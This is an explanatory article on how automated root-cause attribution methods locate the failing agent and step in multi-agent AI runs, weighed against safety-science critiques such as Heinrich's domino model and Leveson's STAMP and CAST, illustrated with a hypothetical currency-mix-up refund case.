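# Single-root-cause analysis and AI agent failures: the critique from safety science

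## Root causes, contributing factors and how AI agents fail

Root cause analysis is a family of methods for tracing a failure to its root cause, meaning the one underlying cause, or one of a very few, whose removal would prevent the failure from recurring. Factories, hospitals and airlines have used such methods for decades. Since 2025, researchers have been building programs that apply a version of these methods to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to complete a task in steps. The program reads the record of a failed run and returns one agent and one step number. A developer who receives "planning agent, step 1" knows where to start looking, but does that result explain why the run failed? Accident researchers were arguing over much the same question about factories and ships long before anyone built an AI agent.

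### Agents, multi-agent systems and logs

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes an agent as a language model running in a loop. The model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the result, and repeats the cycle. Surrounding software turns the model's text into actions, feeds the outcomes back, and can hold an action until a person approves it. Verbs like "plan" and "ask" here describe patterns of output and imply nothing about understanding or intent.

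A multi-agent system contains several agents that can affect what the others do or know. The agents usually have different roles in one task, and they may exchange messages or read and write the same files. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found few systems of deliberately connected agents. Most of these were coding tools that hand sub-tasks to worker agents, or customer-service pipelines in which one agent routes a query to another.

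The log is the recorded sequence of steps in one run; many papers call it a trace or trajectory. Somebody has to read it because agents often give no sign of where they went wrong. A traditional program throws an exception at the point of failure, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently and continue to a wrong or unsafe result. Logs are also long, averaging 156 steps across the 1,140 failed runs that Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected in *LongRCA Bench*. In one of those runs, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly lodging prices as totals for two nights. Later checks corrected an unrelated error in the food and activity budget but not the lodging total.

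Failure attribution means identifying which agent and which step made a run fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed using a language model to do this. In the simplest method, the model receives the original question and the whole log, and must give an agent's name, a step number and a reason. Even if no agent made an obvious mistake, the model is instructed to "decide one single agent". The human experts who produced the reference answers had the same instruction, so neither could answer that no particular agent was at fault.

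Later work has mostly kept to a single answer. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. The prompt in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) includes the instruction to "find the FIRST failure". *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with geographic data, has a model weigh several candidate causes and select exactly one as primary, with a warning not to pick the earliest automatically. The best method tested on the full LongRCA Bench found the reference step in only 24.1% of runs. Better models may well raise that figure, but it measures agreement with a human answer of the same form, so it can't show whether a failure should be attributed to one agent and one step.

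### Where root cause analysis came from

The phrase "root cause" belongs to an older view of accidents. Herbert William Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company, published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. According to *Examining the foundation*, an article in Safety+Health magazine, the book drew on 75,000 cases, 12,000 from insurance records and 63,000 from plant managers. Heinrich attributed 88% of accidents to the unsafe acts of persons and 10% to unsafe machines, and called the remaining 2% unavoidable. He described an injury as the end of a fixed sequence: ancestry and social environment, a fault in the person, an unsafe act or physical hazard, the accident, and the injury. He compared this sequence to a row of falling dominoes, in which removing one keeps the rest from falling.

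*Linear and Latent Failure Models*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, connects the domino model with the search for a root cause, meaning whatever started the chain. But Heinrich's practical advice was to look at the other end of the chain, near the accident. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, quotes his instruction that analysis should stop at the "first proximate and most easily prevented cause". On Heinrich's own figures, that cause would usually be something a worker did, and Manuele complains that safety programmes went on to correct workers without changing the design of the work.

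Heinrich's figures are weak. Manuele looked for the original research and could not find it. The safety consultant Judith Erickson told Safety+Health that the accident reports had been filled in by supervisors, some of whom had a stake in blaming the employee. Other studies found unsafe acts and unsafe conditions about equally often. One of them, covering 91,773 cases reported in Pennsylvania in 1953, attributed 92% of nonfatal injuries to hazardous mechanical or physical conditions and a similar share to unsafe acts, which is possible only if most accidents had more than one cause. Heinrich's defenders reply that an unsafe act may follow from poor training or the wrong tools, and that in his 1931 book he also told management to take responsibility for prevention.

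The "five whys", a technique from the 1930s that the carmaker Toyota made famous, has the investigator trace causes back from the accident by repeatedly asking why. For example, a machine stops because an overload has blown a fuse. The overload happened because a bearing lacked oil, and the bearing lacked oil because metal scrap had got into the oil pump and worn its shaft, so the pump delivered too little. If only the fuse is replaced, the machine will soon stop again, but keeping the scrap out should prevent the whole sequence from recurring. The questions have no natural end, however. Asking why the scrap got in could lead to the pump's design, if it never had a filter, or to maintenance, if it had one that nobody inspected. In practice investigators stop when the organisation has no more answers or cannot control the next cause.

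Root cause analysis is now routine in manufacturing, aviation, nuclear power, medicine and IT, and some regulations require it. United States rules require nuclear plants to determine the cause of significant quality problems and prevent them from recurring. Transplant programmes must analyse patient deaths and graft failures. The rule for experimental rocket flights refers to causes in the plural, requiring permit holders to identify "all root causes" of an anomaly in a safety-critical system. Yet "there is no root cause" has become a common saying among IT engineers.

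### Necessary, sufficient, and sufficient only together

Much of the dispute depends on what kind of cause an investigator has found. A but-for cause is one without which the failure would not have happened. A sufficient cause is enough to produce the failure by itself. Causes are jointly sufficient when they are enough together but none is enough alone.

A fire aboard the bulk carrier *Nanticoke* shows how these combine. On 20 July 1999, an engineer cleaned a fuel filter on a generator. Within about an hour, fuel was spraying from the filter, a hot part of the engine had ignited it, and smoke had filled the engine room. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter of Johnson's handbook on accident reporting, treats the leak and the ignition source as each necessary for the fire and together sufficient to cause it.

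A contributing factor is any condition or event that helped produce a failure, whether or not it would have been enough on its own. Someone had modified the *Nanticoke*'s filter cover, removing the groove that helped a copper gasket to seal. The ship carried no spare gasket, so the engineer heated the old one to soften it and reused it, which may have made the seal worse. Johnson's handbook distinguishes the causal factors that characterise one incident from root causes that threaten future safety. By that standard, there is a strong case for calling the modified cover a root cause, since it could leak again on the next voyage. The spray of fuel was a causal factor specific to this incident.

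The but-for test is known to fail when, for example, two agents each issue a command that would have ruined a batch of goods on its own. Removing either command would not have saved the batch, so neither passes the test, and it would follow that nobody caused the loss. Du and Chen (2026) address this in *Audita*, a proposed auditing system for multi-agent systems. In the cases they study, their solution is equivalent to the NESS test from the law of negligence, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Both commands then count as causes, and Audita grades each at one half. The system also treats omissions, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt, as possible causes.

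### The refund case

Suppose a company uses four agents to pay refunds. It owes one customer 5,000 yen, about $33 at 150 yen to the dollar, but it sends $5,000.

| When | What happened | What would have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A month earlier | The company removed human approval for large refunds | Keeping the rule, so that a person compared the payment with the order |
| Step 1 | The planning agent asked for the refund amount without specifying a currency | Asking for the amount and the currency |
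| Step 2 | The lookup agent returned "5000" without saying yen | Returning "5000 yen" |
| Step 3 | The checking agent tested only the format of the number | Checking the number against the order, or rejecting an amount with no currency |
| Step 4 | The payment agent sent $5,000 | Confirming the currency before paying |

Assume that the agents after a corrected step would have used the better information properly, and that the person approving refunds would have noticed the discrepancy. That last assumption is generous. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who face a stream of approval requests can slide into approving by reflex. Granting it, each row of the table holds a but-for cause. Write M1 to M4 for the mistakes at the four steps and A for the approval rule being in force:

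loss = M1 and M2 and M3 and M4 and not-A

Together, the five conditions were sufficient to cause the loss, but it would not have happened if any one of them had been different. Even the payment agent's mistake, the most direct of the five causes, did harm only because an unlabelled number had passed a check and no person reviewed the agent's payment before it reached the bank.

Only four of the five are in the log, which runs from the planning agent's request to the payment. The company had dropped its approval rule a month earlier. In LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest recorded step that introduced a decisive error that nobody repaired, and a method must answer with the number of a step in the log. Even a very capable model could not return "the company dropped its approval rule" as the step at fault. Adding the company's settings to the log would show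 that no approval was required, but the model still could not choose a setting as its answer, because a setting is not a step that an agent took. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) uses a scheme that could include the dropped rule, since it lists governance among nine kinds of failure and lets a reviewer assign both primary and contributing causes.

Investigators working from the same facts could name different causes in the refund case, depending on where their method has them stop. One looking for the earliest decisive error would name the planning agent. One following Heinrich's advice to take the nearest cause that is easy to prevent would name the payment agent. One who prefers the most direct evidence might name the lookup agent, which left out the one word that mattered. One who keeps asking why the money could leave without anyone looking at it would name the approval rule.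 *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that one trace may support several causal explanations, as when one worker introduces a planning error, another acts reasonably on bad data and a third exposes the defect. It still advises naming the first upstream failure that the trace can support.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was, complicates the choice further. The missing currency at step 1 looks like an obvious mistake to a reader who knows that $5,000 went out. But if nearly all of the company's earlier refunds had been in dollars, the same request would have worked every day until then. Automated attribution starts from knowledge of the outcome, as any diagnosis must. In one of the two test settings in their 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues also gave the judging model the correct answer to the original task, which generally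 improved its accuracy. The correct answer helps to show that a step was wrong, but it does not establish whether the agent had any reason at the time to act differently.

### Four positions

Researchers who build attribution tools defend giving a single answer because it is useful for repair. *DCFA* (2026) calls the decisive error, a mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success, "the most actionable point for repairing task failure". Nancy Leveson's systems-theoretic approach is based on STAMP, a model that treats accidents as failures to enforce safety constraints through control and feedback. An investigator using it would ask why nothing in the company could stop a $5,000 payment. Proponents of the "new view" hold that human error is a symptom of trouble in a system, so finding a mistake is the start of an investigation. Others keep causal analysis and would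 report all five causes of the refund loss. They include users of James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which accidents happen when gaps in several layers of defence line up.

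## The case for naming one decisive error

When a team of agents fails, the developer usually has to choose one thing to change first, such as a prompt, a tool or the model behind one of the agents. The log may hold dozens of messages that could plausibly be the cause, and the visible mistake may be far from what led to it. People who build attribution tools are trying to solve this problem, and they have good reasons for naming only one agent and one step.

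### What a single answer offers

Most flaws in a log do no lasting harm. An agent returns incomplete search results or formats an answer badly, and another agent corrects the mistake. *DCFA* calls these minor deviations and contrasts them with errors that later steps are unlikely to catch. If an agent fails to find a fact, another can look it up later, but if it makes the fact up, the rest of the run may depend on it. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, describe a team of agents that had to use Wikipedia to estimate the earnings from collecting bottles. One agent repeatedly failed to find bottle prices there. The decisive error came later, when the agent responsible for validation used an assumed price. A list of every flaw in that log would have included both the failed searches and the assumed price without showing which had determined the result.

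Reading logs by hand is also slow. Three annotators spent 23 to 31 hours each labeling 184 failed runs for Zhang, Yin and colleagues' 2025 study of failure attribution. They spent roughly 80 hours in total, or about 26 minutes per failure, even though many of the logs were short. In *DCFA*'s measurements, the simplest automated method took about 15 seconds and the slowest about five minutes. A company with thousands of failed runs a week could not have experts read them all, so failures without an automated verdict would often go undiagnosed.

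Single labels are easy to count, too. If 90 of a company's 200 failed refunds are labelled as the lookup agent's error, the company knows which agent to work on, even if some of those labels are wrong. Single labels are also easy to mark right or wrong, so researchers can use them to compare methods and train new ones. *AgenTracer*, for example, trained a small model on failures labelled automatically, either by replaying runs with a step changed or by deliberately inserting faults. The model beat much larger general-purpose models by up to 18.18%.

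*Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), argues that a diagnosis narrows the search for a repair, even if the developer then has to work out what the change should be. A multi-agent system has many parts that someone could change, including each agent's instructions and memory and which agents send messages to which. Trying changes at random wastes computing time and often fails.

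### The formal definition

Zhang, Yin and colleagues defined the decisive error by asking what would have happened if one action had been different. The recorded run is τ, and at each step t, one active agent, i, takes one action. The outcome function Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, so Z(τ) = 1 for every run under investigation.

The next element is an intervention, written here as I(i,t). It takes the run, replaces agent i's action at step t with a correct one, and lets the run continue from there. A step contains a decisive error if this one replacement turns failure into success:

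Z(τ) = 1 and Z(I(i,t)(τ)) = 0

All the agent-and-step pairs that pass this test form the set C(τ). Since C may have several members, a last rule picks the one with the smallest step number:

(i\*, t\*) = the pair in C(τ) with the smallest t

The agent i\* is the "failure-responsible agent" and t\* is the decisive error step. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition and makes two of its conditions explicit. The replacement action must be feasible, meaning that the agent had the means to take it. Everything before step t must also stay unchanged, while the system runs again from step t onward.

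That second condition matters in the refund case. Suppose the planning agent had asked for the amount and the currency, but every later message stayed exactly as the log recorded it. The lookup agent would still have returned "5000", and the payment agent would still have sent dollars. Correcting step 1 helps only if the other agents get to respond to the better question. The refund case assumes that they respond properly, so all four steps belong to C:

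C = {(planning agent, 1), (lookup agent, 2), (checking agent, 3), (payment agent, 4)}

The rule returns (planning agent, 1). A developer can use this result because it identifies a change that would have been enough to prevent the failure, at a point before any other agent has worked with an ambiguous number. All four mistakes pass the same test, so the definition does not treat the planning agent's as worse than the other three. The rule picks the planning agent because it acted first, and whether that is a good reason is a question about the definition.

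In practice, the programs rarely carry out the intervention. Rerunning a system costs money, and a run that has sent emails or payments may be impossible to restore. Xia and colleagues say that their judging model estimates from the log whether the correction would have worked, without executing the corrected run. Other researchers do test the verdict. According to *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026), a method called DoVer edits the state of the run at the suspected point and checks whether the failure goes away.

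### Who&When and the first scores

Who&When, the dataset on which most later methods report their results, contains the 184 labelled failures, which come from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks involve browsing the web and general reasoning. A program assembled the teams behind 126 of the runs, and their logs average 8.7 steps. The other 58 runs came from hand-built systems such as Magentic-One, and their logs average 51.6 steps. For each run, the annotators recorded the responsible agent, the decisive step and a written explanation, though they did not always agree at first.

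Zhang, Yin and colleagues compared three methods of using a model to find the decisive error in a log. In the simplest, all-at-once, the model sees the whole log before answering. In the step-by-step method, it reads the log from the beginning and decides after each step whether the decisive error has occurred, stopping at the first yes. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats the process on that half until one step remains.

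The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Some combinations did worse than random guessing, and even reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were not accurate enough for practical use. These figures date from 2025 and are best read as a starting point.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also found that the results were more reliable in aggregate than individually. A method that often named the wrong agent in single runs could still show fairly well, over many runs, which agents failed most. This supports the argument from counting, provided that the errors are scattered. Xia and colleagues found that they are partly systematic. The agents most often blamed wrongly included the verification expert in the program-built teams and the web-browsing agent in the hand-built ones. Both work at points where earlier mistakes first become visible, so the judging model blames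 the agent where a mistake appears instead of the agent that made it. Both were also among the most common true sources of failure. The totals may therefore look right partly because the wrong verdicts fall on agents that fail often anyway. In a system whose checking agent was sound, the same bias could lead developers to repair the wrong part.

### How the 2026 methods work

Later methods mostly try to trace how an error spreads through a run. *DCFA* has a language model list the minor deviations in a log, then builds a dependency graph, in which arrows run from a step to the later steps it influenced. The model adds an arrow only if it judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It then uses the graph to propose a decisive error.

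A second stage checks the proposal against its neighbours in the graph. *DCFA* has a model write a corrected version of the run and then estimates the outcome when only the first i steps are corrected. It scores each outcome by its similarity to the right answer, S(i), and credits step i with the improvement it adds:

ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

The search moves backward and forward along the arrows as long as it finds steps with a positive ΔS, and a model then picks the decisive error from those steps. This stage raises the average accuracy on steps only from 30.05% to 32.74%, while the running time goes from 32 to 300 seconds. *DCFA* also uses the correct answer to the task, which a developer investigating a live failure may not have.

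*DCFA* changes the definition for runs in which several errors combine and no single correction would have rescued the result. C is then empty and the original rule returns nothing, so *DCFA* chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. One such run concerned a missing character in a program written in Unlambda. At step 8 a browsing agent returned incomplete definitions, at step 9 the coordinating agent passed them on unchecked, and at step 12 another agent made up a solution from them. Correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped without fully resolving the failure. *DCFA* named step 12, the most influential error rather than the earliest.

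*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also builds graphs, but it separates two kinds of information. One graph records how steps used each other's content, whether or not anything was wrong. The other starts from suspicious steps and traces where their errors came from and which later steps adopted or corrected them. The method splits long logs into segments, and the model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the rest.

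Deng and colleagues give the example of a task that required counting the films common to two rankings. A browsing agent retrieved a table at step 12, an assistant compared the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five. The table contained the sixth film, *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, but the assistant left it out and counted the film below it instead. Someone who knows that step 16 used the table from step 12 can clear the browsing agent, because the information it supplied was right. When Deng and colleagues removed these links between steps from the final decision but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

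ReCast, the method of Jin and colleagues, uses a language model's hidden states instead of having the model reason about the log in words. These are the internal numbers the model computes for each step as it reads the log, and ReCast compares them with the average for steps in successful runs. A smaller network, trained on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs to separate root-cause steps from the rest, then ranks every step in a new log but does not explain the ranking. On one set of runs from a different benchmark, TraceElephant, the step labelled as the root cause came first only 35.7% of the time but was among the top five 78.0% of the time, which may be good enough for a developer willing to check five steps.

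AgentLocate, which Xia and colleagues propose, stays closer to the 2025 approach. One model, the judge, names an agent and a step. Three evaluators with differently worded instructions then review the same log. They see the judge's answer but can give a different one. Each reports its confidence, and the method selects the agent-step pair with the most confidence behind it. It then trains the judge on these reviews, and the retrained judge gives the final answers.

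The scores have risen a good deal since 2025, as the following results show. For each method they give its best or main configuration.

| Method and model | Test runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2025 results | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| AgentLocate, Qwen2.5-7B | Who&When, held-out runs of program-built teams | 69.1% | 38.1% |
| ReCast, Qwen3.5-27B | Who&When | not given | 41.6% |
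| DCFA, DeepSeek-R1-671B | Who&When | not given | 43.5% |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| ReCast, Qwen3.5-27B | Who&When Pro, 1,251 text runs | not given | 91.4% |

The figure for DCFA combines 53.2% on program-built teams with 22.4% on hand-built systems. The rows can't be strictly ranked, because they differ in test runs, models and access to correct answers. Better models explain only part of the progress. DeFA reached 52.7% with GLM-5.2, but when Deng and colleagues gave the old all-at-once method the same model, it found the right step in 17.9% of runs.

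The high scores at the bottom of the table come from an easier kind of test. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. The advantage of this method is that the label doesn't depend on an annotator's judgment. But Qi and colleagues warn that artificial failures tend to be more regular than those in deployed systems, where missing context and unreliable tools can act together. ReCast had also trained on other runs from the same benchmark. A random guess was right 25.7% of the time on *Who&When Pro*, compared with 5.8% on the hand-built systems of *Who&When*.

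Long logs remain difficult. On Who&When logs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step in only 17.2% of runs, though competing methods did worse.

A developer who only wants to know roughly where to look may need less precision. The all-at-once method with GLM-5.2 came within three steps of the label in 68.5% of runs, close to DeFA's 71.7%, and with another model it did slightly better than DeFA. A margin of three steps on either side covers most of a nine-step log, so these results are less impressive than they sound. Still, they suggest that the elaborate methods are worth using mainly when the exact step matters, for instance when a program will make the repair itself.

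### Whether attribution leads to better repairs

All these scores measure agreement with a label, but the builders' argument also requires that acting on the label makes agents succeed more often. There is less evidence for that. Qi and colleagues compare 29 attribution methods and mark fewer than half as supporting repair. They conclude that evaluation is still only weakly connected to what happens after the diagnosis.

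Deng and colleagues report the most encouraging result. They used DeFA to replace the failure analysis in Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from logs of past runs into written instructions for later tasks. The system learned from 100 spreadsheet tasks, and they tested it on another 100. They ran it with two models, starting each once with instructions written by a person and once with instructions written by a model. Accuracy rose in all four settings, by 6 to 15 percentage points and by 9 on average. The largest gain was from 63% to 78%.

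The comparison was demanding because the original Trace2Skill already analysed failures in its own way. But with 100 test tasks, a gain of 6 points means six more tasks solved. DeFA supplies an error category and an explanation along with the step, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from naming a single step. Deng and colleagues note that they have tested this use only on spreadsheets.

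Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, measured the value of a single-step repair more directly. They took failed runs by small models in simulated environments, listed possible replacement actions at several steps, and let the agent continue many times from each one. The value of a repair was its net gain:

net gain = chance of success with the new action − chance of success with the original action

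The subtraction is necessary because these agents behave partly at random, so a failed run may succeed on a second attempt without any correction. The definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues compares one recorded failure with one corrected run and does not account for this randomness.

Choosing the right repair mattered a great deal in some environments. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, choosing the repair based on the agent's own reruns gave a 7-billion-parameter model a net gain 0.71 higher than choosing at random, which means it added about 71 percentage points to the chance of success. This strongly supports the idea that one well-chosen change can rescue a run. In a simulated shop, the advantage in reward was 0.16 for the same model and 0.31 for another. The advantage was only 0.10 on τ²-bench, the test most like the refund case, where an even smaller model handled retail and airline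 customers by calling tools on a database. In a simple grid world, many failures had no useful single-step repair.

Reading the log was a poor way to find the valuable repair in the household tasks. Liao and Liang took 30 failures already known to have a helpful single-step repair, gave a reasoning model the log and a list of candidate repairs, and told it which agent would continue the run. The repairs it chose had a success probability 0.53 lower than those chosen using the agent's own reruns, partly because the log did not show what was inside closed containers. When the model was told their contents, it usually found the right kind of action, but it picked the best position in only 47% of runs and the gap was still 0.19. In the grid world, where everything is in view, the gap was only 0.06.

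The results also count against preferring the earliest step. In 29 of those 30 household failures, the best replacement was an action recommended by a planning program with full knowledge of the environment. But making it at the earliest available position lost 0.14 compared with choosing the position by reruns. How much a correction helps depends on what the agent does afterwards, and a weak agent may fail to benefit from an early correction that would have helped it later. *DCFA*'s claim that the decisive error is the most actionable point for repair is therefore not true in general, even where a single repair would be enough.

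A repair that is right for one agent can be wrong for another. When a 14-billion-parameter model's reruns were used to choose repairs for the 7-billion-parameter agent in the household setting, the agent lost 0.25. It lost 0.55 to 0.60 when the repairs were chosen using its own successor, the same agent after one more round of training. Attribution tools usually rely on a different, stronger model than the agent under investigation, and companies update their agents often. Liao and Liang recommend that a repair label name the agent and version it applies to.

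Their results still leave attribution a useful role. As few as three reruns per candidate reduced the loss in the household tasks to 0.07. A developer could use a fast attribution method to shortlist candidates, then rerun the actual agent from each one before changing anything.

### What the output is not for

The builders of these methods set limits on how people should use the verdicts. *DCFA* describes its method as a diagnostic tool, not an "automated mechanism for judgment or accountability", because the results depend on a language model's reasoning. That reasoning may go wrong when a failure comes from a fault within a model or from an ambiguous exchange between agents. People who rely on the output without checking it could misread who was responsible, so *DCFA* says that in high-stakes settings it should assist human analysis without replacing it. Xia and colleagues likewise expect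 their method to serve research, development and debugging.

The field's vocabulary makes this limit easy to forget. Papers use the term "responsible agent", and the title of one is a question about who broke the system, but formally the responsible agent is only the one that acted at step t\*.

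## The systems-theoretic view: accidents as failures of control

Under the usual definition, the decisive error behind the refund loss was the planning agent's. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), would instead ask what was supposed to keep the company from overpaying a customer, and why that did not work.

Leveson proposed the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) in 2004. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that older safety tools assume an accident starts with a broken part or a human error. STAMP keeps those causes and adds others, including management decisions and dangerous interactions between parts that each work properly.

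### Safety as a control problem

In STAMP, safety means keeping a system within safety constraints, such as a maximum pressure for a chemical reactor. A loss occurs when interactions between the system's parts break a constraint. The investigator then examines whoever or whatever was supposed to enforce it.

Leveson calls these enforcers controllers. A controller may be a person, a program, a management team or a regulator. It acts on a process through control actions, such as opening a valve, and gets feedback about the results, such as a pressure reading. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its picture of the current state of the process. In a person this is a mental model, while in software it may be a few stored values. If the model is wrong, a controller can follow its rules exactly and still cause harm. For example, a working thermostat next to an open window in winter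 will overheat the rest of the house.

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) says that to keep control of a process, a controller needs a suitable goal, a way to change the process, an adequate model of it and a way to find out what state it is in. The payment agent in the refund case could move money, but its model of the debt was a number with no currency, and it paid without checking further.

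Controllers also control one another. A manager sets rules for a department and receives reports from it, and a regulator does much the same with the company. Leveson calls the whole arrangement the safety control structure, in which control actions pass down and feedback passes up.

Safety is therefore a property of the whole system, and testing the parts separately cannot establish it. Leveson's *Safety-III* compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is safe only in the desert. Similarly, "5000" is a good answer from a lookup agent if the company sells only in dollars.

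### Losses in which nothing breaks

In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. The plant was restarting after a short stop to replace catalyst pellets, and the operators were warming the reactors with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the pellets and gave off gas. When the liquid level in a separation vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed the route to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor burst.

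The automatic system and the relief devices worked as their designers intended. By Leveson's account, no physical control failed before the reactor itself gave way. The operators, who look responsible in hindsight, added heat when the reactor was already too hot and did not respond to alarms. But they had no training in starting up the plant, they regarded the alarms as normal during a startup, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Like the plant's designers, they thought that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

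Europe lost its Mars lander Schiaparelli in a similar way in 2016. According to slides published by IPA, a Japanese information-technology agency, a motion sensor reached the limit of its range 3.7 km above the surface, and the lander's software then calculated a negative altitude. The lander dropped its parachute and switched off its thrusters, which would have been correct if it had already landed, and it hit the ground at 300 km/h.

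Leveson accepts that the designs were flawed in both accidents. But an investigator who compares each part with its specification will not find such a flaw, because it is in the specification itself. Whether the refund case belongs in this group depends on what the company had told its agents to do. If the lookup agent was told to return "the amount" and the checking agent was told to confirm a valid number, then both met their specifications, though an attribution tool would still name one of them as the cause.

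### Root cause seduction

Leveson calls the appeal of a single explanation "root cause seduction". She and Sidney Dekker, a leading proponent of the new view, write in Chemical Processing's *Get To The Root Of Accidents* that assuming an accident has a root cause gives people "an illusion of control". Suppose an investigation blames a badly designed valve. The company replaces it, and perhaps every other valve of that design, but nobody asks how the design got through the company's reviews. Sooner or later a bad pump will get through the same reviews. The accident it causes will look unrelated to the first, and the company will repair the pump. Leveson and Dekker compare this to playing whack-a-mole.

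A company that responded to the refund loss by adding "always ask for the currency" to the planning agent's instructions would be in the same position. The change would probably prevent this mistake. But the agents could still confuse the price of one item with the order total, or pay the same refund twice, and large payments would still go out without anyone checking them.

Leveson describes a real hospital case in which a nurse did not give a patient a necessary drug before surgery. The nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and leaving it out had done no harm. This surgical procedure was new, and nobody had told her it required the drug. Everyone involved thought someone else was giving it, and the electronic record did not specify whose job it was. The event happened three times before an investigation based on Leveson's methods identified these conditions. This is good evidence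 that the obvious root cause, the nurse's omission, left out a lot, but it does not show how well the hospital's later changes worked.

Wong and Pawlicki, who write about radiation treatment for cancer, also treat root cause seduction as a known pitfall. They report that root cause analyses in healthcare have often stopped at human error. Some of the fault lies with the people using the method, since more careful versions also look for conditions such as poor training or equipment design. Wong and Pawlicki find that methods based on a chain of events can improve safety.

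Leveson goes further and writes that "there is no such thing as a root cause". She makes a more modest claim in slides published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, where she says that chains of events should be judged by whether they give the most useful explanation, not by whether they are right or wrong. She also points out in the slides that some people with lung cancer never smoked. A strict enough rule about cause and effect would therefore not count smoking as a cause of lung cancer. Pressure to pay refunds quickly is a similar kind of cause, because it makes losses more likely over many payments even if nobody can show that a particular loss would not have happened without it.

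Her research group, MIT PSAS, still sometimes uses the phrase. In its summary of a 2023 report she co-wrote on laboratory data, the group criticises "local fixes that do not address root causes". She seems to object to the singular "root cause", which implies that an investigation can trace an accident to one starting point and stop.

### The five stages of CAST

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the investigation method that Leveson built on STAMP. *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, Ecosyste.ms' summary of her handbook, divides the method into five stages. Applying them to the refund case requires more facts than the log contains, because CAST depends on finding out why people acted as they did. The additional facts below are invented but ordinary.

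To gather the facts, the investigators define the system and the boundary of the analysis, describe the loss, and identify the hazard, meaning the state of the system that made the loss possible. Here the loss is the $5,000 that the company sent instead of 5,000 yen. The hazard is that the system could pay an amount other than what the company owed. This gives the constraint that the system may not send a refund unless its amount and currency match the order. The boundary includes the agents, the engineers who configure them and the manager in charge of refunds.

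They also describe the events without judging them. At this stage they can write "the lookup agent returned 5000" but not "the lookup agent should have said yen." Leveson treats phrases like "should have" and "could have" as signs of hindsight bias, because they describe what would have been better without explaining what happened. Each one can become a question, such as why none of the messages contained a currency.

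The investigators then model the control structure by drawing the hierarchy of controllers. In this case, the manager is at the top and the payment agent is at the bottom.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback received |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds manager | Sets approval rules and targets for speed | Weekly report on waiting times and complaints |
| Engineering team | Writes the agents' instructions and message format | Alerts when a run stops with an error |
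| Planning agent | Directs the other agents | Their replies |
| Checking agent | Passes or stops a payment | The number to be paid |
| Payment agent | Sends money through the bank | Confirmation that the money left |

The lookup agent acts as a sensor because it supplies the information about what the company owes. The table's last column has a gap because nobody receives a comparison of payments with orders. The manager would learn about an overpayment only if the customer complained, and a customer who was owed 5,000 yen and received $5,000 might not complain.

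A month earlier, the structure had included a person who approved each large refund. Removing that person took away a control action, the power to stop a payment. It also took away feedback, because a reviewer who kept rejecting wrong amounts would have told the manager about the problem.

A CAST analysis examines the part each component played in an accident. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* apply this step to the 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191 in Lexington, Kentucky. The crew took off from runway 26, which was too short for the aircraft, instead of runway 22. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The slides list each component's safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the flaws in its process model and the context in which it acted.

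The crew, for example, thought they were on runway 22. Their airport chart did not show a changed taxi route. The airport had faxed a notice about the change, but the airline left it out of their flight papers. It was dark, and the two runways looked much alike from where they were. The air traffic controller, who was short of sleep and doing two people's jobs, also thought they were at runway 22. His superiors had said only verbally that two people should do those jobs, and the local managers took this as a preference. The analysis continues in this way up to the Federal Aviation Administration.

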